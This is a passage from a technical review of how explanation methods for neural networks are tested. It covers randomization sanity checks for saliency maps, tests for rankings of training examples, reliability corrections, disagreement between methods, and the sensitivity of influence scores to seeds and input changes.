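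The outlines in gradient maps have another source. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}.$$

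In a uniform part of the image, neighbouring $a$'s are the same, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. The outline therefore appears for almost any filter, learned or random. This suggests that stacked layers may behave similarly but doesn't prove it.

### How much similarity should remain?

Failing a randomization test counts against a map only if a faithful map would have changed more. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that a faithful map often would not have changed more, and that some maps pass for a bad reason. They also cite work showing that Integrated Gradients passes when the maps keep their signs, which is consistent with the signed correlations in the 2018 paper.

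The bad reason is noise. For two versions $A$ and $B$ of the same patch of a map, the structural similarity index contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the scores are random numbers, the covariance is close to zero, and so is the index. A method that ignored both the image and the network and drew its scores at random would therefore pass with an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks are statistically similar to noise, which may be part of why they pass.

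Randomizing from the top down also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of an image network up to layer 12, randomized everything above, and applied layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps still highlighted faces, fingers and a flagstick, but not the water or the grass.

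In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer may hardly affect the output. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that the attribution scores should then hardly change either, at least for methods that remove features and measure the effect. In occlusion, for example, a feature's score is the output with the feature minus the output without it. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than $\delta$, each term in this subtraction differs by at most $\delta$, so the score differs by at most $2\delta$.

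These arguments explain why maps stay similar after partial randomization, but not why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues also defend Guided Backpropagation because it clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a test that covered parts of the image with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. But a map of outlines could do well in that test simply because the edges in a photograph tend to belong to its main subject. The two tests conflict, and the conflict doesn't show which of them to trust.

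Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map from a trained network and a map from a random one may both highlight it, and for the trained network that would be correct. In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter explains. They built tasks in which the right answer differs from the obvious one:

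- Half the digits lost their lower half, and the network had to say which ones.
- Some pictures had a rectangle or a circle added to the digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- Two photographs appeared side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the pictures with two objects, it highlighted the one that mattered. It thus passes a modified version of the test it originally failed. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and the original paper warned against relying on visual inspection. The result also doesn't help someone who uses Guided Backpropagation on an ordinary photograph, where they still can't tell a trained network from a random one by its map.

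Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version randomizes the network's layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps did worse than before. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. These changes support the criticism about noise, but roughly nine-tenths of the gap remained.

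Their other version drops similarity measures. It sorts a map's scores into a histogram, calculates the histogram's entropy $\xi$, and reports the relative rise after full randomization:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

with $e$ for the original map and $\hat e$ for the map from the random network. The idea is that a random network should produce a less orderly map. No method did best on every dataset and network. A histogram ignores where the scores are, however. If a map highlights the left half of an image for the trained network and the right half for the random one, it has changed completely, yet this measure is zero.

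A randomization test can still rule a method out, but it can't validate one. If a map stays the same after all the learned weights are randomized, on an image where the network could have used different features, the method isn't describing that network. Passing doesn't show that a map is right, because random numbers pass, and so would a map with every score on the wrong pixel. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak a necessary condition to separate the existing methods.

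### The tests in recent use

Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classes it as a measure of fidelity, its term for faithfulness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic and cites its known shortcomings. In that paper, one version of relevance propagation gave a rank correlation of about 1.00 between attributions before and after the last three layers of a network were randomized. This would be a clear failure by the 2018 standard, but it is ambiguous in light of Binder and colleagues' work because all the layers below were intact.

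*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much depends on the measure. After full randomization, the maps built into its image classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like failure. But the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Both can be true because the maps are smooth and never negative. For two unrelated maps whose scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine is about

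$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the scores vary by a fifth of their mean, this is already 0.96.

A map that looks like edges can still depend on what the network learned, so the resemblance is a reason to run the randomization test but doesn't settle the result. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) ran a check on 100 photographs because its maps looked like the output of an edge detector. Maps from the trained and fully random networks had a correlation of only 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%.

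### Three tests for rankings of training examples

Hanawa and colleagues brought the random-weights test to training-data attribution. They ranked the training examples for a test input twice, with a trained network and with a random one, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation near zero is a pass. They added two tests of their own:

- **Identical class.** The top-ranked training example should have the class that the model predicted for the test input.
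- **Identical subclass.** The experimenter randomly merges the original classes into two, so that cats and trucks might share a label, and trains a model on the merged labels. For a correctly classified cat, the top-ranked example should still be a cat.

They ran these tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression and deep networks, using 500 test inputs and ten repeats. The last two columns give average success rates:

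| Score | Random weights | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine between last-layer representations | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine between all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product of last-layer representations | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
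| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Comparing raw inputs necessarily fails because it involves no model. The other methods that failed had correlations above 0.7 on at least some datasets.

Gradient cosine did best partly because it divides out the lengths of the gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions and gradient dot products kept selecting the same few training examples with very long gradients, whatever their class. For example, if the test gradient has length 1, a training example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of 0.9. An atypical example with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of only 0.1 has a dot product of 1.0, so it ranks higher.

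The other reason is that gradient cosine uses the labels directly. In logistic regression it splits into two factors,

$$\cos(g,g') = \cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),$$

where $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a test input of class 1 has predicted probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so that $r = (-0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$. For a training example of class 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first factor is 0.96. For one of class 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, it is −0.72. Two examples with the same label can never have a negative first factor, so they have a head start in the identical class test.

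The argument extends further than the paper takes it when there are only two classes. The vector $r$ then always points in one of two opposite directions, depending on the label, so the first factor is exactly 1 or −1. In logistic regression, this removes the weights from the formula. For a fixed test label, gradient cosine therefore gives the same ranking for a trained model and a random one, and would fail the random-weights test completely. In a deep network the weights still matter, because they determine the hidden representations. But many comparisons in this field use two classes, such as positive and negative reviews or sheep and cows, and passing the test on a ten-class dataset gives little reassurance about those.

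### Plausible to people, or faithful to the model?

Hanawa and colleagues present only the random-weights test as a check on faithfulness. They describe the class tests as checks on plausibility, meaning whether an explanation convinces its users, and justify these tests by how people react to explanations. Someone who is told that the model classified a picture as a cat because of a similar picture of a dog may stop trusting the model, even if its prediction is right.

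Their own results show that plausibility and dependence on the model do not always go together. The cosine between all hidden layers fails the random-weights test but has the second-best score on the subclass test. The cosine between raw inputs uses no model, yet its success rate on the subclass test is twice that of influence functions. A ranking that listed every example of the predicted class in random order would get a perfect score on the identical class test. The class-match statistic in the X-ray experiments had the same weakness.

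A faithful ranking can also fail the class tests. In a two-class linear model without a constant term, a training example can be the exact opposite of the test input in every feature and have the other label. A training step on this example moves the weights in the same direction as a step on a copy of the test input would. The example therefore supports the prediction just as strongly, and a faithful method may rank it first. That ranking would fail the identical class test because the example has the other label. The class tests are reasonable for choosing examples to show people, but they provide little evidence of what drove a prediction.

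The three tests don't include a version of the shuffled-labels test because it would be too easy to pass. Gradient-based scores are computed using each training example's label, so shuffling the labels of a two-class dataset reverses the sign of about half the gradient cosines before the network has learned from the shuffled labels.

### Rankings that ignore the test input

A ranking can depend on the trained model and still explain nothing about a particular prediction. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) reports representer scores for four photographs that a network had put in the same class. The same three training images ranked highest for all four, in the same order.

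In the representer score $\alpha_i h_i^\top h_{\text{test}}$, only $h_{\text{test}}$ depends on the test input. A well-trained network gives images of one class similar last-layer representations, so $h_{\text{test}}$ barely varies within the class, and the same training images, those with the largest $\alpha_i h_i$, rank highest every time. Sui and colleagues also found that the top images for a single photograph changed with the strength of the weight penalty. The method requires this penalty, but the original network may have been trained without it. Their alternative, which includes an inverse Hessian in $\alpha_i$, gave different lists for different photographs.

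The original representer ranking changes too little from one input to another. A randomization test wouldn't catch this fault, because randomizing the model's weights would still change the ranking. Catching it requires a test that keeps the model fixed and changes the input. The toolkit quanda includes such a test, based on Barshan and colleagues' count of distinct top-ranked images. An edge detector has the opposite fault, since its output depends only on the image.

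### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, asked whether users could compute attribution scores without first training a model. They applied four methods to randomly initialized networks: a logistic regression and a small network for handwritten digits, and a larger network, ResNet-9, for photographs of cats and dogs. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all had linear datamodeling scores above zero, meaning that attribution scores from an untrained network somewhat predicted the outputs of trained ones. These three methods also found deliberately mislabelled examples more often than chance. TRAK did best, and it improved when its scores were averaged over more random networks. Representer scores were close to random.

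They also tried GPT-2, a language model already trained on general text, on a collection of encyclopedia articles:

| Model used to compute TRAK scores | LDS |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning on the articles | 0.182 |
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning on the articles | 0.161 |

The model that had not yet seen the articles did slightly better. The difference may be noise, because the test used only 50 retrained models, and another table in the paper gives 0.169 for what seems to be the same fine-tuned model. In a practical check, fine-tuning on the 60% of articles with the highest scores gave similar results whichever of the two models had supplied the scores.

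This result isn't necessarily a failure of the random-weights test, because the two experiments measure different things. Hanawa and colleagues correlated scores from a trained network with scores from a random one, while Zhang and colleagues compared each set of scores with the results of retraining. For one test input, if two sets of predictions have correlations of 0.18 and 0.16 with the truth, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.94 to 1. Influence functions can therefore pass Hanawa and colleagues' test and still be informative on an untrained network. Correlating TRAK's scores before and after training would directly check whether TRAK passes that test.

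It isn't mysterious that an untrained network's scores contain information. In a two-class logistic regression with all its weights at zero, the predicted probability is one half for every input. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the gradient dot product is

$$g_{\text{test}}^\top g_i = \tfrac14\, y_{\text{test}}\, y_i\; x_{\text{test}}^\top x_i.$$

One can sensibly guess from the data alone that training examples that resemble the test input will support the prediction if they have the same label and oppose it if they don't. In a deep network, the architecture determines what counts as resemblance.

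A further experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores on one network and tested how well they predicted retrained copies of another, ResNet-9:

| Network used for the scores | Size relative to ResNet-9 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9, wider | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| A very small network of the same type | 0.015 | 0.212 |
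| A plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.054 |

For the substitute networks, having an architecture similar to the target's mattered much more than making similar predictions. A tiny relative of ResNet-9 scored twice as high as ResNet-18, which is 150 times its size. Training the substitutes to imitate the target's outputs barely helped, raising ResNet-18's score only from 0.099 to 0.105.

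Whether this is a fault depends on the question the score is meant to answer. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is defined over the models that a training procedure would produce from different subsets of the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) explicitly aims to predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. It shows that influence functions arise naturally from this goal, without assuming that the loss is convex. For someone choosing training data, a score that doesn't need a trained model is useful because it saves the compute of training one.

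A score that is available before training can't reflect what one training run learned and another didn't, but a faithful saliency map can. This is a serious limitation for someone asking why a particular model made a particular prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LDS doesn't evaluate scores for a specific trained network. Their results don't show that every method has this problem, since MAGIC's scores are specific to one training run.

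### Agreement that needs no model

Suppose a saliency map follows the edges in the test image, and a training-data method ranks training images by their visual similarity to the test image. If the test image has a watermark, both explanations will point to the watermark. They would agree just as well for a random network, because both depend on the test image. This worry is realistic because an edge filter reproduced much of the pattern in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment.

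Text has a similar problem. Words whose embeddings have large norms tend to get large gradient-times-input scores, positive or negative, even if the gradient is random. Hiding such a word may also change the network's internal representation the most, and with it the list of influential training examples. This could explain some of the agreement in Han and colleagues' word-deletion test.

The remedy is to repeat the whole comparison on randomized models. Let $A(M)$ be the agreement between the two explanations for the trained model $M$, by whatever measure the experimenter has chosen, and let $M_1,\dots,M_R$ be copies with random weights. The agreement that depends on learning is

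$$\Delta = A(M) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}A(M_r).$$

In Han and colleagues' inference task, hiding the most positive word changed the top ten by 33 percentage points more than hiding a median word. If random networks showed a 30-point gap, only 3 of those 33 points would reflect anything the classifier had learned, while finding no gap in them would make the evidence for agreement much stronger.

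In feature attribution, *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) has already repeated its numerical evaluation with scores from randomized models. The results were worse, as they should be, but one ImageNet measure fell only from 0.181 to 0.148. Without this control, a reader would have credited the method with the full 0.181.

In the randomized control, both explanations should keep the label that the trained model predicted, because with two classes, switching the label reverses the ranking of the training examples. For a classifier built on a pretrained model, the experimenter also has to decide how much to randomize. *More Than Words* (2021), which tests explanations of text classifiers, randomizes every layer except those of the encoder, the part that turns text into internal representations. If the encoder is pretrained, that baseline includes any agreement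 due to pretraining. Randomizing every layer removes the pretrained knowledge too, so the difference between the two baselines would show how much of the agreement comes from pretraining.

A network trained on shuffled labels is a less suitable baseline because it has still learned which label goes with which training example. Two faithful explanations of this network might agree because both correctly describe what it learned, so subtracting their agreement would penalize accurate methods.

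Even with random weights, the subtraction can remove too much. If a photograph contains only a dog, a faithful map of the trained network and an edge map will both highlight the dog. A random network may then show nearly as much agreement as the trained one, so a small $\Delta$ on such images is inconclusive. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs would make a better test, since only one of the two objects can be the reason for the label. The scores from untrained networks raise a related difficulty, because a ranking based on similarity and labels may correctly predict which examples matter.

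A large $\Delta$ is more informative, but it can't show that the explanations are right. For Clark and colleagues' balanced models, both explanations could highlight the watermark because of learned weights, and the subtraction would not remove that shared error.

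## How far each family agrees with itself

The comparisons so far have mostly treated a saliency map and a ranking of training examples as fixed, but either can change when someone retrains the model with a new random seed or switches to another method from the same family. An explanation that doesn't match its own repeat can't closely match one from the other family, so low agreement between the two families may only mean that one of them is unreliable.

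### Why noise limits agreement

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904. Suppose each measured score is a true value plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. When someone correlates two sets of scores, the errors cancel out of the covariance on average but add to the variance of each set. The correlation therefore shrinks:

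$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}.$$

The reliability $r_X$ is the share of the variance in the scores $X$ that comes from true values. It equals the correlation between two repeated measurements. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast proteins, estimates it this way.

If two explanations measure exactly the same thing but have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their observed correlation would be only about 0.45, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. A researcher who found 0.3 might report weak agreement, although the true correlation would be $0.3/0.45$, or about 0.67.

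A saliency map and a ranking of training examples must be translated into scores for the same items, such as the words in a sentence, before they can be compared. The formula therefore uses the reliabilities of the translated scores. For each word, these could be its saliency and the average influence of the training examples that contain it.

Dividing by the square root to recover the true correlation is risky when reliabilities are low. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation can't exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error for the corrected value,

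$$\sqrt{\frac{s_\rho^2}{r_X r_Y} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\,r_X r_Y}\left(\frac{s_X^2}{r_X^2}+\frac{s_Y^2}{r_Y^2}\right)},$$

where $\rho$ is the observed correlation and $s_\rho$, $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the standard errors of the correlation and the two reliabilities. If all three are 0.1 in the example above, the corrected value of 0.67 has a standard error of 0.25. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to beyond 1, which is nearly useless.

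Reducing the noise first is better. Averaging the scores from $k$ independent runs divides the error variance by $k$ and raises the reliability from $r$ to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. With ten runs, reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.91 and 0.87, and the highest possible correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.89. However, the averages describe the training procedure and may not describe the particular network that made the prediction.

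### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, which can easily be false for two explanations of the same network. The network described earlier relies on the edge of an image in half of all training runs and on the centre in the other half. If both explanations are exact, they agree perfectly within each run. But between two runs, each explanation matches its own repeat no more often than chance, so its reliability across seeds is zero and the formula wrongly predicts that the two explanations won't agree at all.

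*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* confirms that error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it, and gives separate corrections for correlated errors and for errors that grow with the size of the score.

Reliability across seeds is therefore appropriate when the map comes from one network and the ranking describes others, as with TRAK scores averaged over several models. When both explanations describe the same network, the researcher should keep that network fixed and repeat only the random parts of each method, such as the noise in SmoothGrad or the sampling of training examples to estimate the Hessian. Gradient times input has no random parts, so its reliability by this standard is 1.

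Scores can have a reliability of 1 and still be wrong, because the formula counts repeated errors, such as a bias toward training examples with large gradients, as part of the true value. An edge detector would also have a reliability of 1, even though its output doesn't depend on the classifier.

The formula is also exact only for ordinary correlations. *The reliability paradox*, a study of psychological tests, applies it to rank correlations too, where it is an approximation. The formula doesn't cover the overlap between two top-ten lists. For such lists, a researcher can compare the overlap between families with the overlap between repeats of each method.

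### One network, several saliency maps

Different feature-attribution methods often disagree about which features matter most to the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022 and measured it on real datasets by comparing the methods' top-ranked features and overall rankings. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) found the same disagreement on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, but argued that most of it comes from the choice of baseline.

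To test this, they generated data from known formulas, in which each feature contributed separately to the output, and trained 200 networks for each setting. For each feature, they correlated its attribution scores over 1,000 test inputs with its true contributions. When they standardized the inputs, most methods tracked the true contributions well, particularly Shapley-based methods and those that used the average input as a baseline. Gradient times input did much worse when effects were non-linear.

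The plain gradient was a poor estimate of how much each feature contributed, even when effects were linear, because it is the same for every input while the contribution varies. But with linear effects it separated ten relevant features from ten irrelevant ones almost perfectly. The best method therefore depends on whether someone wants to know how much a feature contributed or whether the model uses it at all.

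Koenen and Wright conclude that their results contradict the disagreement problem. That goes too far, because they compared the scores of one feature across many inputs, whereas a user compares the features of one input. Take the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ averages 2, and explain its output for the input $(1, 2.1)$:

| Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
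| Zero | 1 | 2.1 |
| Average input | 1 | 0.1 |

The two baselines give scores for $x_2$ that differ by the same constant on every input, so the scores have a correlation of 1. But for this input, the baselines rank the features differently. Koenen and Wright also left out correlated features and interactions, which can cause further disagreement, as the interaction in the $x_1x_2$ example did.

More runs won't remove this kind of disagreement, because it isn't noise.

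### Equally accurate models, different reasons

A single method can also give different answers for models that perform about equally well. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's action, such as steering left at low speed, from a description of the surrounding traffic. They kept the 100 sets of boosted decision trees and 32 graph neural networks that performed within 5% of the best. For each scene, they then ranked about 40 features by absolute SHAP score.

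They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all models rank the features identically. It averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the graph networks. For $m$ models, the average rank correlation between two of them is

$$\frac{mW-1}{m-1},$$

which gives about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks. A saliency map from one of these networks says almost nothing about how another network ranks the features, even though both are about equally accurate.

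Some of this disagreement may arise because the SHAP scores describe different road users. Each model first picked a road user as the cause of the action, and its scores describe that road user's features. Among correct predictions, where the models had picked the same road user, $W$ rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The increase for the networks might be an artefact, because unrelated rankings from $m$ models have an expected $W$ of $1/m$. If only seven networks predicted a scene correctly, chance alone would give 0.14.

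Spieker and colleagues find it reassuring that the tree models largely agreed about the most important features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, where 0 is meant to represent chance. But the version of kappa they cite sets chance agreement at half the features. If each model marked just one of 42 features as important at random, both would leave nearly all the others unmarked, and this kappa would be about 0.91. With five important features, it would still be 0.58. High agreement about the top features therefore needs to be compared with the agreement between random lists of the same length.

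### Rankings of training examples

*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) compared training-data methods on BERT classifiers for film-review sentiment and natural language inference. For each of 100 test inputs, it correlated the scores that different methods gave to 500 training examples. Influence functions gave rankings similar to those of the gradient dot product, and relative influence gave rankings similar to those of gradient cosine, so including the Hessian made little difference to the rankings. Rankings based on the similarity of the model's internal representations correlated only modestly with any of the gradient-based rankings.

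Yet the different lists often did equally well in removal tests. For 50 test inputs, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 500 top-ranked training examples, retrained the model, and measured the fall in the probability of the original prediction, in percentage points. In another test, they used each sentiment training example as the test input and checked whether the method ranked that example first:

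| Method | Fall, sentiment | Fall, inference | Finds the example itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 2.9 | – |
| Euclidean similarity | 54.0 | 26.6 | 100% |
| Influence functions | 52.6 | 40.7 | 0.01% |
| Gradient dot product | 51.6 | 44.6 | 0.01% |
| Relative influence | 53.7 | 34.7 | 95.8% |
| Gradient cosine | 52.8 | 27.9 | 95.9% |

On sentiment, the removal test hardly distinguishes between methods that completely disagree about which training example best explains an input copied from the training set. Removing 500 examples may be too coarse a test, especially if most of them share the predicted label. The falls are also far larger than the 6-point fall Han and colleagues measured after removing 1,000 of 10,000 film sentences. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't discuss this difference.

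The training-data method also affects whether a shortcut is visible. For HANS pairs that the model wrongly labelled as entailment, the training pair ranked highest by influence functions had an average word overlap of 0.43 between its two sentences, barely above the 0.40 for random pairs. The average overlap was 0.55 with gradient cosine and 0.56 with Euclidean similarity.

### Three ways to compare two rankings

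Schoenegger and Roth used three measures in their 2026 comparison of training-data methods based on gradients, internal states, embeddings or shared words. The tasks included mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, and each measure compares how two methods treat the same 1,000 training documents:

- **Representational alignment** compares how the methods see the training documents, without any test input. For each method, take the table of similarities between every two documents. The measure is the cosine similarity between the two methods' tables, after centring.
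- **Functional alignment** is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for all the training documents, averaged over test inputs. The moderate agreement within groups and weak agreement between them, mentioned earlier, refers to this measure.
- **Cross-method predictability** is the pairwise measure described earlier, the accuracy with which one method's scores predict how the other orders two random documents. Guessing gives 0.5.

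Representational alignment was high within the gradient group and between the two embedding models. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs of methods from the same group, though for one pair of gradient-based methods it fell to 0.56 on a general instruction-following dataset. Across groups, only pairs of a shared-word method and an embedding method exceeded 0.65.

Schoenegger and Roth treat predictability as a measure of local agreement. This needs some care, because they draw the document pairs at random from the whole list. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share that they order in opposite ways. The classifier that predicts one method from the other has a single weight, fitted separately for each test input, and the weight can be negative. If one ranking is the exact reverse of the other,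 the classifier still gets every pair right. Without ties, the accuracy is therefore roughly

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5 or −0.5, and 0.65 corresponds to 0.3 or −0.3. Schoenegger and Roth report high predictability but negligible functional alignment between simple gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method. By this formula, the two methods probably correlate positively for some test inputs and negatively for others, so the correlations cancel in the average. They would then be poor substitutes for each other in a comparison with a signed saliency map, where the direction of an effect matters.

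Schoenegger and Roth read the training documents that four methods ranked as most similar to a given document, to see what the methods respond to. A shared-word method often picked up repeated prompt templates. The gradient, internal-state and embedding methods often grouped safety refusals with statements of a model's knowledge cut-off date, although the topics are unrelated. A word-match test would probably fail on such a list.

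All the models generated text. Schoenegger and Roth note that alignment may differ for simpler classification tasks, so their figures can't be used as reliability estimates for a sentiment classifier.

### A new seed, a new ranking

Later work supports Karthikeyan and Søgaard's finding that influence rankings depend on the seed. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. An image received a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when it came later. Across several seeds, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each selected inconsistent sets of influential examples.

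Panda and colleagues measured consistency by dividing the number of examples that two sets share by the number of distinct examples in the two sets combined. Two top-ten lists with five examples in common therefore score 5/15, or 0.33, rather than 0.5.

Averaging over seeds gives a stable score but may hide variation between training runs that the user cares about. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise has no effect. The averages are equal, but the first example matters more to someone who trains once, and the second to someone who trains many models and keeps the best.

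Panda and colleagues' alternative measures an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could tell from the training signals whether the example was included. The score $\mu$ is the distance between two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that are as hard to tell apart as training with and without the example. Their algorithm estimates $\mu$ from one training run. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, the scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models.

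The comparison uses only three seeds, and its measure of variation favours the new method. The measure divides the standard deviation of an example's scores by their average, so scores near zero look unstable even if their order hardly changes. The new method takes the largest value of $\mu$ over many thresholds, which tends to keep its scores away from zero.

Even the true effect of removing an example may not repeat. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image networks repeatedly with and without individual examples and tested whether each example's average effect differed from zero. The table gives average p-values, where a high value means that noise could easily explain the effect:

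| Training images | What varied | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence functions | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 handwritten digits | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| 150 handwritten digits | Batches only | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | Batches only | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

The problem may be worse than these figures indicate, because the test compares each of 50 models trained with an example to each of 50 trained without it and treats all 2,500 pairs as independent. The p-values can't go into Spearman's formula, which requires reliabilities.

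Gradient cosine scores vary far less across seeds than the effects of retraining do, and Nguyen and colleagues interpret this stability as overconfidence. The scores are probably stable partly because they depend on the labels, which are the same for every seed. None of the methods' average scores correlated with the average effect of retraining. A study that selected its training-data method for repeatability alone could therefore end up with one that is consistently wrong.

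### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and made barely visible changes to the test image that didn't change the predicted class. Randomly shifting every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels among the top 1,000 for three feature-attribution methods. The maps look more stable to a user than this figure suggests, because their overall shape didn't change substantially, and the top-ranked pixels can change within a bright region that stays in the same place.

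"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested influence functions on a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers. Randomly changing the image's pixel values by about 10 levels lowered the rank correlation between the old and new influence scores only to 0.8. The network and the measure differed from those in the saliency tests, so this result doesn't show that influence rankings are generally more stable than saliency maps.

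Changes designed to disrupt the ranking had a much larger effect. Ghorbani and colleagues calculated how the influence of the top three training images depended on each pixel of the test image, then moved every pixel slightly in the direction that reduced that influence. With changes of 8 levels, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the old and new influence scores were essentially uncorrelated. For one sunflower, the top images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to red and pink roses, while the network's confidence that the image was a sunflower increased.

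The explanations may still have been right. A small change to the input can move it to a region where the network's gradient really is different, even if the output is nearly the same. An accurate gradient map then has to change too. But someone who sees only one map or one list can't tell how much of it would stay the same after a change too small to notice.

No one seems to have checked whether the same small change to an image disrupts both kinds of explanation. If it does, their errors are correlated, and Spearman's formula would be wrong for comparing them.

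### Are influence functions fragile, or the tests of them?

Basu and colleagues reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence estimates are a poorer match for the effects of retraining in deeper and wider networks. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated part of this work in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, using Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. They ran each experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of network size. They attributed the different result to the lack of statistical tests in the original.

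The networks in this experiment were very small, however, with only five units per layer in the tests of depth. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell sharply in larger networks, much as Basu and colleagues had found. The reply therefore weakens the evidence from small networks but doesn't remove the problem in large ones.

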